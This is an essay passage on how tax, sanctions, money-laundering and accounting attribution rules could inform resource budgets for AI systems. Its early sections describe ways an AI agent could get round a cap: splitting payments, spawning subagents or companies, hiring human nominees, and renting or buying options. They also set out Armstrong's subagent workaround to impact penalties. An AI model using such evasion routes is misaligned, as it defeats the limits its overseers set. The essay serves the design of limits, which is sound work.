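# Anti-avoidance rules in tax, corporate and financial law as models for AI resource limits

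## How a limit on an AI system's resources can be avoided

Anti-avoidance rules are the parts of tax, company and financial law that stop people from escaping a tax or a limit by rearranging what they hold. For example, an investor may spread shares among relatives and shell companies to avoid reporting a large stake in a company, and a taxpayer may move income into a trust to avoid tax. Legislators and courts have spent about a century working out how to trace such holdings back to the person behind them. Some researchers want to give an AI system a budget, a stated upper limit on the money, computing power or property it may hold or use. A budget that counts only what the system holds in its own name is easy to get around in similar ways.

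The case for budgets starts from the observation that a capable AI system may seek resources as a means to its goals. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so a capable enough planner would plan to get both. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith similarly argues that if money, computing power, energy or skilled labour would help a system pursue its objectives, a sophisticated planner's plans should reflect that. Carlsmith also allows that training might instil habits that steer a system away from such plans, since developers will select against any power-seeking they can see.

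### Budgets as something to prove

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals that aim at a quantitative guarantee of safety, which is stronger than a good record in testing. Each proposal has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

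Resource limits suit this scheme because they are numerical. "Total spending stays at or below $10,000" is already a formula, while nobody has one for "do no harm". In 2013 Omohundro listed the constraints that early systems should provably satisfy: run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably under specified conditions, and limit self-improvement so that these constraints survive it. A system that cannot gain resources has little means of acting on a drive to acquire them. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed moving the check into the chips, which would run a program only if it carried a proof of compliance. In a later online comment, Omohundro wrote that he expected provable protection of that hardware to permit "hard controls on the compute available to AIs".

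Proposed budgets range in scale from a single job to a whole model. *Agent Contracts* (2026) sets a budget for one job through a formal contract. One of the contract's seven components caps the tokens (units of text) a model may use, its calls to outside software and its time. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that governments cap whole models at 10²⁷ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in total and 10²⁰ per second when running.

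The weak point is the phrase "relative to the world model". Omohundro warned that theorems are only as good as the models behind them, and that a system with a motive to break a constraint would look for states of the world that the model gets wrong. For a budget, the error can be as ordinary as a missing bank account. If the model contains only one account, a proof that spending never passes $10,000 can be valid while the system directs a million dollars through accounts the model omits.

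### Four ways round a limit

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy supplies and caps it at $10,000, counting only the account that carries the agent's name.

The simplest way to avoid a limit is to split up the resource use. If the cap applies to each purchase, a $30,000 server can be paid for in four instalments of $7,500. Computing power is just as easy to split. If each model is capped at 10²⁰ operations per second, ten models running at nine-tenths of the cap together run at nine times the limit for one model.

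A subagent, an AI agent that another AI agent starts or instructs to do part of its work, can hold resources that its parent is not allowed to hold. If each new agent has its own $10,000 allowance and can start more agents, the cap doesn't limit the total, so some designers deduct a subagent's allowance from its parent's. A company works equally well, since it can open accounts and own property in its own name. Omohundro anticipated a version of this in 2013, though with more concern for survival than for resource limits. In that account, a system could protect itself by making copies or by creating proxy agents that promote its goals.

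An AI agent can avoid a limit on its resources by paying someone to buy a server, keep it at home and run it on request. The agent's account then shows a wage but no server. Lawyers call this person a nominee, someone who holds a thing in their own name on behalf of another. Agents can already look for such people online. In February 2026, *RentAHuman.ai* (Pereira, 2026) described a new marketplace on which AI agents hire humans for jobs in the physical world. As of December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, a direct connection for AI agents, and payments in escrow. The number of profiles doesn't measure the volume of trade, but an agent with a modest balance can use the service.

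Relabelling changes a resource's legal form but not its use. An agent that may own no more than 100 processors can rent 1,000 by the hour and own none. It can also buy an option, a contract that gives the right to buy something at an agreed price before an agreed date. The holder of an option on a warehouse does not own the building, but gains if its price rises and can buy it when needed.

### Armstrong's subagent

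One repair would be to limit what an agent is able to do, whatever its accounts show. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in 2020 that subagents defeat this repair too. He was criticizing a family of impact penalties, which a designer subtracts from an agent's reward when the agent changes the world, or its own power, too much. One of them, Alex Turner's attainable utility preservation, penalizes the agent for any change in how well it could pursue some other goal if it switched to that goal. Money and computing power help with nearly every goal, so the penalty discourages the agent from gaining power.

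*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* makes its argument with a robot on a grid of squares. The robot earns its reward when any robot steps on a blue button in the east. Its power is measured by how soon it could reach a red button, and the penalty compares this with how soon it could have reached the button had it never moved. The robot starts eight moves from the red button. Suppose, for illustration, that each move of delay multiplies the value of pressing the red button by 0.9. The starting position is then worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. A square two moves from the button is worth 0.81, so a robot there is penalized for the difference, 0.38. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one. If the penalty is large enough, the robot's best route is a long, winding corridor that stays at least eight moves from the red button.

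The robot has three parts beside it that it can assemble into a second robot. It builds the second robot, programs it to walk down the short corridor and press the blue button, and stays where it is. When the second robot is one square from the red button, the first is still eight moves away. The value stays at 0.43 and the penalty at zero, because the formula covers only what the first robot could do. In a variant of the grid where even the winding corridor passes too near the red button, building the second robot scores higher than any route the first could walk itself.

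To escape the penalty, the first robot has to give up some control over the second robot, which it builds. If the first could shout "go south!" and the second would obey, the red button would be one turn away and the penalty would return. The second robot's own movements are also restricted. If it walked onto the red button, the first robot's score would rise as the second approached, because the first could wait for the button to go down. The workaround therefore weakens the limit from "do not become able to press the red button" to "do not press it".

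Other versions of the penalty fail more completely. Some compare each action with doing nothing for one turn. The robot avoids this penalty by programming its creation to stand still for two turns and act freely afterwards, which keeps the robot's own path to the red button unchanged throughout construction. From then on the robot does nothing, which is never penalized.

Armstrong argues that counting the second robot's power as well would require the designer to define a subagent in advance. This is difficult because the thing rolling down the corridor might be a boulder, and it makes no sense to ask where a boulder would have gone had it decided to turn south. Legislators face the same difficulty when they decide which relatives, companies and employees count as extensions of one person. They use attribution, which treats what one party holds as held by another for the purpose of a limit.

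The trick works because the power that the penalty measures (reaching a red button) differs from the power that the agent uses (reaching a blue one). In his reply, also from 2020, Turner proposed measuring the agent's ability to achieve its own main goal, and penalizing it for becoming more able to do that than it would have been after doing nothing. A subagent that kept this measure low would also limit the agent's success, so the agent would have no reason to build it.

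Armstrong found a gap in the new version as well. Inaction still incurs no penalty, so an agent that already has a subagent can stay idle forever without being penalised. The agent can also avoid a penalty for building the subagent by programming it to hold the agent back for one turn if construction finishes on schedule, but not if it finishes a turn late. Continuing and pausing then have the same value at every stage, so the penalty never registers a gain. Turner broadly agreed with Armstrong that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can alter what the penalty measures. He treated this as a flaw in how the formula defines inaction, and thought its persistence through every other repair was only modest evidence that it could not be fixed.

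Both sides' arguments concern ideal planners that pursue a reward function, so they don't show how often real systems would do any of this. Turner has since called this a misconception about trained models, because reward adjusts the network during training and need not become its goal. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models look for loopholes.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

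In Armstrong and Turner's exchange, each repair exposed a similar gap, a pattern that AI safety writers call the nearest unblocked strategy. When designers forbid a planner's highest-scoring action, the planner picks the best one that remains. That action often resembles the forbidden one, because whatever made the first score well usually makes similar actions score well too. For example, a cleaning robot told not to break white vases may break a blue one.

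This kind of avoidance requires a system that chooses actions by their results, a domain with too many alternatives to a banned action for anyone to list, and designers who cannot write down everything they care about. In noughts and crosses, designers who ban the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none has the same effect. There are too many ways of directing money and machines to check them all.

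In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program named Eurisko to design fleets for a wargame tournament. The rules required each fleet to hold back a minimum share of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko's designs used warships as tenders, which swapped places with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers changed the rule starting in 1982. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, one of which rewarded a damaged ship for sinking itself so that it would not slow the fleet.

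Safety writers suggest listing what a system may do rather than what it may not. For a budget, that would mean approving each account and supplier by name and blocking all others. This helps against hidden accounts, but the system could still rent processors, hire people or buy options through an approved supplier.

### Avoidance and evasion, rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish avoidance from evasion, though the word "loophole" is used for both. Avoidance is lawful and means arranging matters so that the tax, as written, does not fall due. Evasion is unlawful and usually involves concealment or a false statement. For example, England taxed houses by their number of windows from 1696 to 1851, and some owners avoided the tax by bricking windows up. An owner who had twelve windows but swore to having nine was evading it.

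The distinction between evasion and avoidance also applies to AI budgets. An agent that falsifies its spending log breaks the rule, and the remedy is better inspection. But if a cap covers only the agent's own account, the agent can hire a nominee to spend on its behalf without breaking the rule. Inspection won't prevent this, so the cap has to be rewritten.

Whoever rewrites a limit can choose between a rule and a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, fixes its test in advance. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves the judgement to whoever applies it, usually after the event. Drivers can know before setting out that the speed limit allows 69, and a camera can enforce it, but it still allows 69 in fog, when that speed may be dangerous. The duty of care covers fog and other conditions that nobody thought of, but it leads to arguments about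 what was reasonable.

A guaranteed-safe scheme leans towards rules because its specification has to be mathematical, but automatic checking has limits. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and must decide whether to let it run, given that the program must never perform a certain forbidden act. Watching a program run will eventually expose any violation, but no list of rules backed by machine-checkable evidence can clear every safe program. The proof uses a program that tries to solve a puzzle and commits the forbidden act only if it finds a solution. Certifying that program as safe means certifying that the puzzle has no solution, and no procedure can do that for every puzzle. The theorem also applies to budgets, since the forbidden act can be spending more than $10,000.

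A time limit makes checking possible, since a checker can run the program for the permitted number of steps and see what it does. Pérez-Acle also proves that any checker that is always right must use nearly all of those steps on some programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents with bounded memory and computation, whose safety becomes decidable in principle but is still too slow to compute in general. A cap on computing power thus makes other rules easier to check, besides limiting the system directly.

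A limit on spending is easier to enforce. A payment gate adds the next payment to the recorded total and blocks the payment if the sum exceeds the cap, so it does not need to predict what the agent's code will do next. This is a checkable rule, meaning that a program can apply it using recorded facts, without judging anyone's purpose. However, the record omits the nominee's server unless an attribution rule adds it.

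### The five parts of a limit

Most limits in tax, company and financial law have the same five parts, though the limits look very different. The right-hand column lists these parts for the purchasing agent's cap.

| Part | What it settles | The purchasing agent's cap |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity limited | What the limit measures | Money paid out of a bank account |
| Holder | Whose total counts | One named agent |
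| Attribution test | Which other parties' holdings count as the holder's | None |
| Threshold | The amount that triggers the rule | $10,000 |
| Consequence | What happens at that amount | The bank blocks the payment |

This layout shows which part of the cap each method of avoidance exploits. Relabelling exploits the quantity, because a lease or an option is not what the limit measures. Using subagents, companies or hired people works because the attribution test is empty. Splitting works when the threshold applies to each piece separately and nobody adds the pieces together.

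The entry for the holder raises a difficulty that does not arise with human taxpayers, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot own property. The bank account in the example belongs to the company that opened it, whatever name the account carries. A limit on what an AI system owns would therefore have no effect, since the total would always be zero. For an AI system, a holding has to mean a resource whose use the system can direct, whoever has legal title to it. This includes a bank account the agent can spend from and a cryptocurrency wallet it has the key to, but not a company pension fund it cannot access. Under this definition, the company and its agent can both hold the same $10,000, so a program that totals their holdings has to count it only once.

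## Counting ownership through chains of companies

The purchasing agent's cap has no attribution test, so nothing held by a company the agent sets up counts against it. The most common way to fill that gap is to look at who owns the company's shares. Share registers record ownership as numbers, so a program can do the calculation. When companies own other companies, lawmakers also have to decide how to count indirect stakes. If X owns 60 percent of A, and A owns 60 percent of B, US sanctions law counts 60 percent of B as X's. EU money-laundering law and US tax law multiply the two stakes and count 36 percent.

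In the examples below, X is the person whose holdings are to be counted, and A, B and C are companies. Unless otherwise stated, every share carries one vote and an equal part of the profits.

### The 50 Percent Rule in US sanctions

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs economic sanctions for the US Treasury, lists people and organisations whose property it has frozen. Americans generally may not deal with these "blocked persons". A blocked person could get round the freeze by moving assets into companies not on the list. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) therefore extends the freeze to any company in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, whether or not OFAC has listed it.

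The calculation starts with the companies nearest to the blocked persons and works down. At each company, the stakes that blocked persons hold are added together. If the total reaches 50 percent, the company becomes a blocked person too, and its whole stake in any other company counts at the next step. If the total falls short, the company drops out of the calculation. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb points out that no part of the company's stakes in other companies is then attributed to the blocked minority owner, not even a proportional share.

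According to the law firm White & Case, OFAC announced in February 2008 that it would presume a blocked person to have an interest in any company in which that person owned at least 50 percent. Until August 2014, however, it told inquirers informally that it did not combine the stakes of several blocked persons, so a company in which two blocked persons each owned 49 percent fell outside the rule.

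OFAC's published answers to common questions include five worked examples, under number 401. In each of them X is a blocked person.

| Example | X's own stakes | Stakes one level down | Stake counted for X | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of A | A owns 50% of B | 50% of B | B is blocked |
| 2 | 50% of A and 50% of B | A and B each own 25% of C | 25% + 25% = 50% of C | C is blocked |
| 3 | 50% of A and 10% of B | A owns 40% of B | 40% + 10% = 50% of B | B is blocked |
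| 4 | 50% of A and 25% of B | A and B each own 25% of C | 25% of C, through A only | C is not blocked |
| 5 | 25% of A and 25% of B | A and B each own 50% of C | Nothing | C is not blocked |

In the first example, X is entitled to only a quarter of B's profits, but the rule counts half of B because A is blocked and the rule attributes A's whole stake to X. In the second, the rule adds stakes held through two companies, and in the third it adds a direct stake to an indirect one. In the fourth, X's quarter of B is below the threshold, so the rule doesn't count B's 25 percent of C, and C isn't blocked. In the fifth, X is entitled to a quarter of C's profits, the same share as in the first example, but the rule counts none of it because both companies fall below the threshold.

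The rule counts only ownership, so a company that a blocked person runs while owning 45 percent of its shares falls outside it. The 2014 guidance advises caution with such companies because OFAC may list them later, and notes that in a few sanctions programmes, such as the one on Cuba, OFAC also blocks companies based on control. The US Commerce Department modelled its affiliates rule for export controls on the 50 percent test.

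### Multiplying and adding in EU law

EU money-laundering law uses ownership percentages to identify the beneficial owner of a company that wants a bank account. A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns, controls or benefits from something held in another's name. The directive that still applies in December 2026 treats a stake of more than 25 percent as an indication of beneficial ownership, but it leaves room for disagreement about how to measure a stake held through other companies.

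In October 2022 a law firm asked the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, how banks should calculate indirect ownership of a customer. It described three methods in use. Some banks multiplied the stakes along the chain and checked whether the product exceeded 25 percent. Others followed the chain upwards as long as each link exceeded 25 percent. A third group looked for someone who held more than half of a company that itself held more than 25 percent of the customer. The firm thought multiplication was too easy to get round. It gave the example of a chain of four links with stakes of 100, 100, 50 and 50 percent, where it said real control was obvious. Multiplication would miss the owner, because the product is exactly 25 percent and the threshold was *more than* 25. The authority's website still lists the question as under review.

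The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) settles the matter for all member states at once. It applies from 10 July 2027, a date that International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026) was still giving in November 2026. Article 52 adopts multiplication, with two changes. The threshold becomes 25 percent *or more*, which brings in the law firm's four-link chain. Where the same person holds stakes through several chains, the bank multiplies along each chain and adds the results:

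X's stake in C = the sum, over every chain from X to C, of the product of the stakes in that chain.

The article covers voting rights and rights to profits as well as shares. If a company issues shares with extra votes, a program would have to do this sum separately for votes and for profits. The calculation is more complicated when companies own shares in each other.

Under Articles 51 and 53, a bank must also test for control, whatever the result of the multiplication. A person controls a company through ownership by holding 50 percent plus one of its shares or votes. Control passes down a chain only if it exists at every link. Article 53 also lists several other means of control, such as a right to appoint most of the board.

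Article 54 covers chains that combine majority control at one level with a smaller stake at another. A person is a beneficial owner if they control a company that holds 25 percent or more of the customer, or if they hold 25 percent or more of a company that controls the customer. Someone with 60 percent of a company that owns 30 percent of the customer meets the first test, although multiplying the two stakes gives only 18 percent.

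The Euro Banking Association's *Managing the Transition into AMLR* (2026), a guide from an industry body, not the regulator, works through an example that uses all of these tests. Company A owns 65 percent of the bank's customer, and company B owns the other 35. Three people own A: P with 65 percent, Q with 25 and R with 10. R also owns 65 percent of B.

- P's stake in the customer is 65 percent of 65 percent, or 42.25 percent. P also controls A, which controls the customer.
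- R's stake through A is 6.5 percent and through B 22.75 percent. Neither reaches 25 percent alone, but together they make 29.25. R also controls B, which holds more than 25 percent of the customer.
- Q's stake is only 16.25 percent. Q is a beneficial owner all the same, under Article 54, because Q holds a quarter of a company that controls the customer.

Multiplication alone would have left Q out. The association expects the new rules to significantly increase the number of people banks must treat as beneficial owners, and says many banks will have to reassess the ownership of all their corporate customers.

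### A gate and then a proportion in US tax law

Section 318 of the *Internal Revenue Code*, the main US tax statute, combines a threshold like OFAC's with multiplication like the EU's. It applies only where another provision of the Code refers to it, such as the one on companies buying back shares from an owner. The tax on that payment depends partly on how much of the company the seller still owns afterwards. Without attribution, an owner could appear to sell out while a spouse and children kept the business.

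For shares held by a company, the threshold is 50 percent of the company's value. If A owns 100 shares of C and X owns 60 percent of A, the Code treats X as owning 60 of those shares. If X owns only 49 percent of A, it treats X as owning none. Attributed shares count as the person's own at the next step, so a long chain is worked out from the bottom. Suppose X owns 60 percent of A, A owns 60 percent of B, and B owns 60 percent of C. A then counts as owning 36 percent of C, and X as owning 21.6 percent. Every link meets the threshold because the threshold applies to the stake at that link, not to the product of the stakes.

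Whether the threshold applies depends on the legal form of the intermediary. Partners and the beneficiaries of trusts and estates are counted as owning a proportional share of its holdings, however small their interest. A 49 percent partner in a firm that holds 100 shares of C counts as owning 49 of them, but a 49 percent shareholder in an ordinary corporation with the same 100 shares counts as owning none. Congress lowered the threshold to 10 percent in section 958, which helps to identify the American owners of foreign companies. That section also treats a company with more than half of the votes in another as holding all of them, which is close to OFAC's method.

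Section 318 also treats a person as owning the shares of a spouse, children, grandchildren and parents, but not those of brothers and sisters. A grandmother therefore counts as owning her grandson's shares, but he does not count as owning hers. Family shares count toward the 50 percent threshold for attributing a company's holdings to its shareholder. If X owns 30 percent of A and X's husband owns 20, X reaches 50 percent, and half of A's shares in C count as X's. An option to buy shares counts as the shares themselves.

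Section 318 does not let shares pass through two family steps in a row, because otherwise a long chain of relatives could all count as owners of one family's company. In an example from the IRS regulations, a father and two sons each own a third of a company. Each son counts as owning two thirds, his own shares and his father's, and the father counts as owning all of it. Neither son counts as owning his brother's shares through the father. The three totals add up to about 233 percent because the same shares count for several people, so each total can be compared with a legal threshold, but adding them would overstate what the family owns.

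A second limit concerns shares attributed downwards. A company counts as owning everything that its 50 percent shareholder owns, and a trust generally counts as owning what its beneficiaries own. Shares could once be attributed down to a trust from one beneficiary and up again to another, so two strangers who benefited from the same trust each counted as owning part of the other's shares. Congress ended this sideways attribution in 1964. Shares can still be attributed up and then down. In the regulations' example, A owns all of companies X and Y, so shares held by X count as A's and then as Y's.

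### The same structures under each method

The three methods give the same result in simple cases. If X owns all of A and A owns all of B, B counts as X's. The table below shows structures where the results differ, assuming that X has no relatives who own shares, no special rights and no agreements with other owners.

| Structure | US sanctions | EU regulation | Section 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X owns 25% of A and of B; each owns 50% of C | Counts 0%: C not blocked | 25%: X is a beneficial owner | 0% |
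| X owns 49% of A and of B; each owns 50% of C | Counts 0%: C not blocked | 49%: X is a beneficial owner | 0% |
| X owns 40% of A; A owns 60% of C | Counts 0%: C not blocked | 24%, but X is a beneficial owner under Article 54 | 0% |
| Three links of 60% | Counts 60%: last company blocked | 21.6%, but X is a beneficial owner through control | 21.6% |
| Three links of exactly 50% | Counts 50%: last company blocked | 12.5%: X is not a beneficial owner | 12.5% |
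| X owns 49% of A; A owns 50% of C | Counts 0%: C not blocked | 24.5%: X is not a beneficial owner | 0% |

The sanctions rule misses the second structure, although X is entitled to nearly half of C's profits. Multiplying the stakes has the opposite weakness, because the result shrinks with each extra company even if X can outvote everyone else at every level. Three links of 60 percent leave X with 21.6 percent of the last company's profits, and five links of 51 percent leave about 3.5 percent. The EU added the control test to deal with this, and it catches the chain of 60 percent links. It does not catch the chain of exact halves, because a half is one share short of a majority. A bank might still find control there on other grounds, since a half-owner can often veto decisions, but it would have to read the companies' documents to know.

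The methods give different results because multiplication measures the share of the profits that reaches X, while counting the whole stake once X's holding meets a threshold roughly measures X's power over the company. Section 318 multiplies, so it measures how much X benefits, but it ignores any stake held through a corporation in which X owns less than half.

Power matters more for an AI system's budget, because the budget has to cover whatever the system can direct. Suppose an AI agent directs the votes on 60 percent of a company's shares, and the company has $100,000 in the bank. The agent can decide how all of that money is spent, so the OFAC approach is right to charge the full $100,000 to the budget. Multiplication would charge only $60,000. But at 49 percent, the OFAC approach would charge nothing, even if the other 51 percent belonged to hundreds of people who never vote. A cautious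 designer could run both calculations and charge the larger result, which would be $100,000 at 50 percent or more and $49,000 at 49 percent. This would use up part of the budget on money that the agent may have no power to spend. One extra share could also still add about $50,000 to the total when it brings the agent to 50 percent.

A budget also needs a number, while OFAC's rule and the EU's determine only whether a company is blocked or whether a person is its beneficial owner. Section 318 gives a number of shares, which a program could add to other holdings and compare with a cap. Given a complete and honest list of who owns what, a program can still check the arithmetic in all three, applying the 50 percent gate, the multiplication and the family steps regardless of why anyone bought the shares.

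### Stakes just below the gate

Any ownership threshold gives a holder a reason to stay just below it. Under the sanctions rule and section 318, cutting a stake in a company from 50 percent to 49 removes everything the company owns from the holder's total. When stakes are multiplied along the chain, a one-point cut changes the product only slightly, but the 25 percent threshold applied to the product creates the same incentive. The law firm's chain of 100, 100, 50 and 50 percent comes to exactly 25 percent. If the third stake falls to 49, the product is 24.5 percent, neither of the last two stakes is a majority, and the owner is no longer counted.

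Legislators can lower the threshold. The EU regulation requires the Commission to assess by 10 July 2029 whether some kinds of company are risky enough to need a lower one, normally no more than 15 percent. A lower threshold makes hiding harder, since a holder at 14 percent needs more partners than a holder at 24, but holders can still stay just below it.

A more direct remedy is to add the stakes of people who are likely to act together. The Euro Banking Association's guide gives the example of a family of five who each own 20 percent of a company, so that nobody reaches 25 percent. If the members work together, their family ties can amount to control by other means, and the bank then has beneficial owners to report. If there is evidence that they all act independently, the bank has none to report and checks the company's senior managers instead. Section 318 would apply without any evidence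 of how the family members act. If the five are a married couple and their three children, each parent counts as owning 100 percent and each child 60 percent. The sanctions rule does not count the shares of an unblocked relative, so it would count 20 percent if only one of the five were blocked.

Given that last result, a blocked person might try to avoid the rule by passing shares to a relative until the remaining stake is below half. This fails for property in the United States or held by an American, because OFAC does not recognise a transfer made without its permission, and the property stays frozen. Elsewhere, selling shares can take a company out of the rule, but only if the sale is genuine.

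OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), published on 31 March, describes transfers in which a blocked person gives up property only on paper. In one of its examples, an oligarch moved a private jet into a trust for his wife and went on flying in it. The advisory lists warning signs:

- a price that no independent buyer and seller would have agreed
- a transfer to a relative or close associate
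- a transfer with no apparent business purpose
- a needlessly complicated structure, especially one in a secretive jurisdiction
- the blocked person's continued involvement with the property
- a transfer shortly before or after the person was put on the sanctions list
- evasive answers to questions about that person's role

No single sign or combination of signs is conclusive. OFAC recommends looking for these signs when there is information that a blocked person used to have an interest in the property.

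The advisory followed several cases in which a stake under 50 percent had not protected the people who relied on it. *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes three from 2025. GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, managed an investment for the Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov after OFAC had blocked him. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing entity was not blocked because no blocked person owned half of it. OFAC called the opinion wrong and imposed a penalty of $215,988,868. IPI Partners, a private equity firm that had received similar advice about Kerimov's money, settled for $11,485,352. A lawyer who had managed a trust connected with a sanctioned oligarch settled for $1,092,000.

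In each of these cases, OFAC relied on what people knew, or should have known, from their own dealings with the oligarch or his representatives. GVA's managers, for example, had dealt personally with Kerimov and with the nephew who acted for him. The cases show that people cannot rely on the ownership arithmetic when they have reason to know better. They are weaker evidence of how OFAC would treat someone without such dealings who checked the share register in good faith and found a 49 percent stake.

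Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 advisory changed the 50 Percent Rule. Davis Polk argues that it erodes the bright line the rule used to provide between ownership and control. Jenner & Block sees the rule as still in place, but as the minimum that a firm must check. On either view, adding up ownership percentages is no longer enough. The legal basis for checking more is older than the advisory, which is only explanatory and lacks the force of law. The 2014 guidance already defined a blocked property interest to include interests "of any nature whatsoever", direct or indirect, and warned about companies that a blocked person controls with less than half the shares.

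A program could check some of the warning signs from records, such as the dates of a transfer and a listing, or a family relationship if someone has recorded it. It takes judgement to decide whether a price was reasonable or a structure needlessly complicated, and what the signs show together.

The case of Vladimir Potanin shows how a family rule can replace much of this judgement. Potanin, one of the richest people in Russia, transferred a Cypriot company called Sentimare to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for the benefit of one of his four minor children. None of the children was blocked, so nothing on the share register linked the company to him. OFAC concluded that he had kept an interest in the foundations, stopped them from moving money through American banks, and in June 2024 put Sentimare and the foundations on its list. Under a rule like section 318, if the foundations counted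 as trusts, the shares would have been attributed from each foundation to a child and from the child to Potanin, with no need to investigate his intentions. The same rule would also attribute a grown son's shares to his father even if the son had not spoken to him in years.

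## Control without majority ownership, and consolidated accounts

If X owns 40 percent of a company and a contract lets X hire and dismiss its managers, X can decide how the company spends all of its money, though the share register may show only the 40 percent stake. The sanctions rule and section 318 would still count none of the company's assets as X's, and multiplying the assets by X's ownership share would count 40 percent.

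Accountants preparing accounts for a group of companies choose which companies to include by testing for control, the power to decide what another party does, with or without a majority of its shares. Without this test, a parent could leave out a company it runs, along with that company's debts. Tax and banking law have their own control tests, which rely more on numbers.

### Power, returns and the link between them

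Consolidation means reporting a parent and the entities it controls as if they were one. The main international standard on the subject, IFRS 10, became EU law through the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012). Under IFRS 10, an investor controls a company only if it meets three conditions:

- **Power.** The investor has existing rights that let it direct the activities that significantly affect the company's returns, such as buying and selling, research or raising finance.
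- **Variable returns.** What the investor gets from the company rises or falls with the company's performance. Dividends and fees count, and so does fixed interest on a loan, because the borrower may default.
- **A link between them.** The investor can use its power to affect its own returns. Someone who mainly exercises power for other people's benefit is an agent and does not control the company.

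In one of the standard's examples, investor A has 40 percent of the votes and twelve others have 5 percent each. The split of votes alone doesn't show whether A has power, since nine of the others could together outvote it. But a shareholder agreement lets A appoint and remove the managers and set their pay. That right gives A power, even if A has never used it and is unlikely to. A's shares give it variable returns, which it can affect through its choice of managers. Changing the agreement takes two thirds of the votes, and the other shareholders have only 60 percent, so they cannot remove the right without A's consent. An investor with 34 percent could also block such a change.

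Without such a contract, whether an investor has power depends on how easily the other shareholders could outvote it. An investor with 48 percent has power if thousands of people hold the rest, none of them holds more than 1 percent, and they have no arrangement to act together. An investor with 45 percent doesn't have power if two others hold 26 percent each. If eleven others hold 5 percent each, the 45 percent stake is inconclusive, and the accountant has to look for further evidence, such as whether the investor chooses the managers in practice.

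Turnout at past meetings can also matter. In another example, an investor has 35 percent and the other holdings are small, but shareholders have recently cast 75 percent of all votes. At that turnout, a majority requires more than 37.5 percent of all votes, so the investor lacks power. If turnout had been below 70 percent, the investor's shares would have been a majority of the votes cast. If the evidence is still inconclusive, the standard treats the investor as not having control.

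Unlike section 318, IFRS 10 counts an option only if its holder could realistically use it, so an option to buy shares at a price far above their value does not count. The timing of a purchase can also determine who has power. If shareholders need 30 days' notice to call a meeting, an investor whose contract to buy a majority of the shares completes in 25 days already has power, because the present owners cannot change the company's policies before then. If the contract completes in six months, the present owners still have time to change those policies, so the investor does not yet have power.

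It is harder to tell an agent from a controller. A fund manager who earns a market fee and owns 2 percent of the fund is an agent, even with wide discretion over its investments. A manager who owns 20 percent may control the fund if the other investors can dismiss the manager only for breach of contract. But if an independent board can replace that manager every year, the manager is an agent. A single party's right to dismiss the manager without giving a reason is enough to make the manager an agent.

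Under this test, an AI system would normally control nothing, because it has no right to profits and would be an agent, since its operator can shut it down without giving a reason. Everything it directs would count as the operator's. That suits accounts, whose readers want to know who bears the losses, but not a limit on the system itself. A budget could keep the first condition and drop the other two, since a system that can appoint a company's managers can direct its money whether or not it profits.

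### Adding up a group's accounts

Once accountants find that one company controls another, the parent's accounts include all of the subsidiary's assets, debts, income and cash flows, whatever proportion of the shares the parent owns. The accounts show the other owners' share separately. Accountants cancel the parent's stake against the subsidiary's capital and remove all loans and sales between the two to avoid counting anything twice.

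Suppose the purchasing agent has $10,000 and puts $4,000 into a company it controls by contract, and outsiders put in $6,000. The agent's account then has $6,000 and the company's has $10,000. Consolidation gives $16,000, the amount the agent can direct. The agent's $4,000 stake is not counted separately, because that money is already in the company's account. If the company then lends the agent $3,000, the total is still $16,000. Counting only 40 percent of the company's money would have given $10,000 before the loan, leaving out the outsiders' $6,000 that the agent now controls.

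### Enron and the 3 percent convention

The American rules took their present direction after the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Enron had kept debts out of its accounts by using special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships with a narrow purpose such as financing one asset. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), known as the Powers Report, examined these deals for Enron's board.

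In the 1990s, a company could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested an amount equal to at least 3 percent of the entity's assets, and kept that money at risk throughout. The other 97 percent could be debt, and the company could guarantee the loans. It could therefore bear nearly all of the risk while showing none of the debt.

One of Enron's partnerships, Chewco, failed even this test. In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had formed an investment partnership, JEDI. Enron left JEDI out of its consolidated accounts because the two partners controlled it jointly. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to leave JEDI and invest in a larger partnership, so it needed a new partner to keep JEDI off its balance sheet. Enron helped one of its own finance employees, Michael Kopper, to form Chewco, which bought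 the CalPERS stake for $383 million. Chewco raised the money from three sources:

- a $240 million loan from Barclays Bank, which Enron guaranteed
- a $132 million advance from JEDI itself
- $11.5 million of "equity", or almost exactly 3 percent

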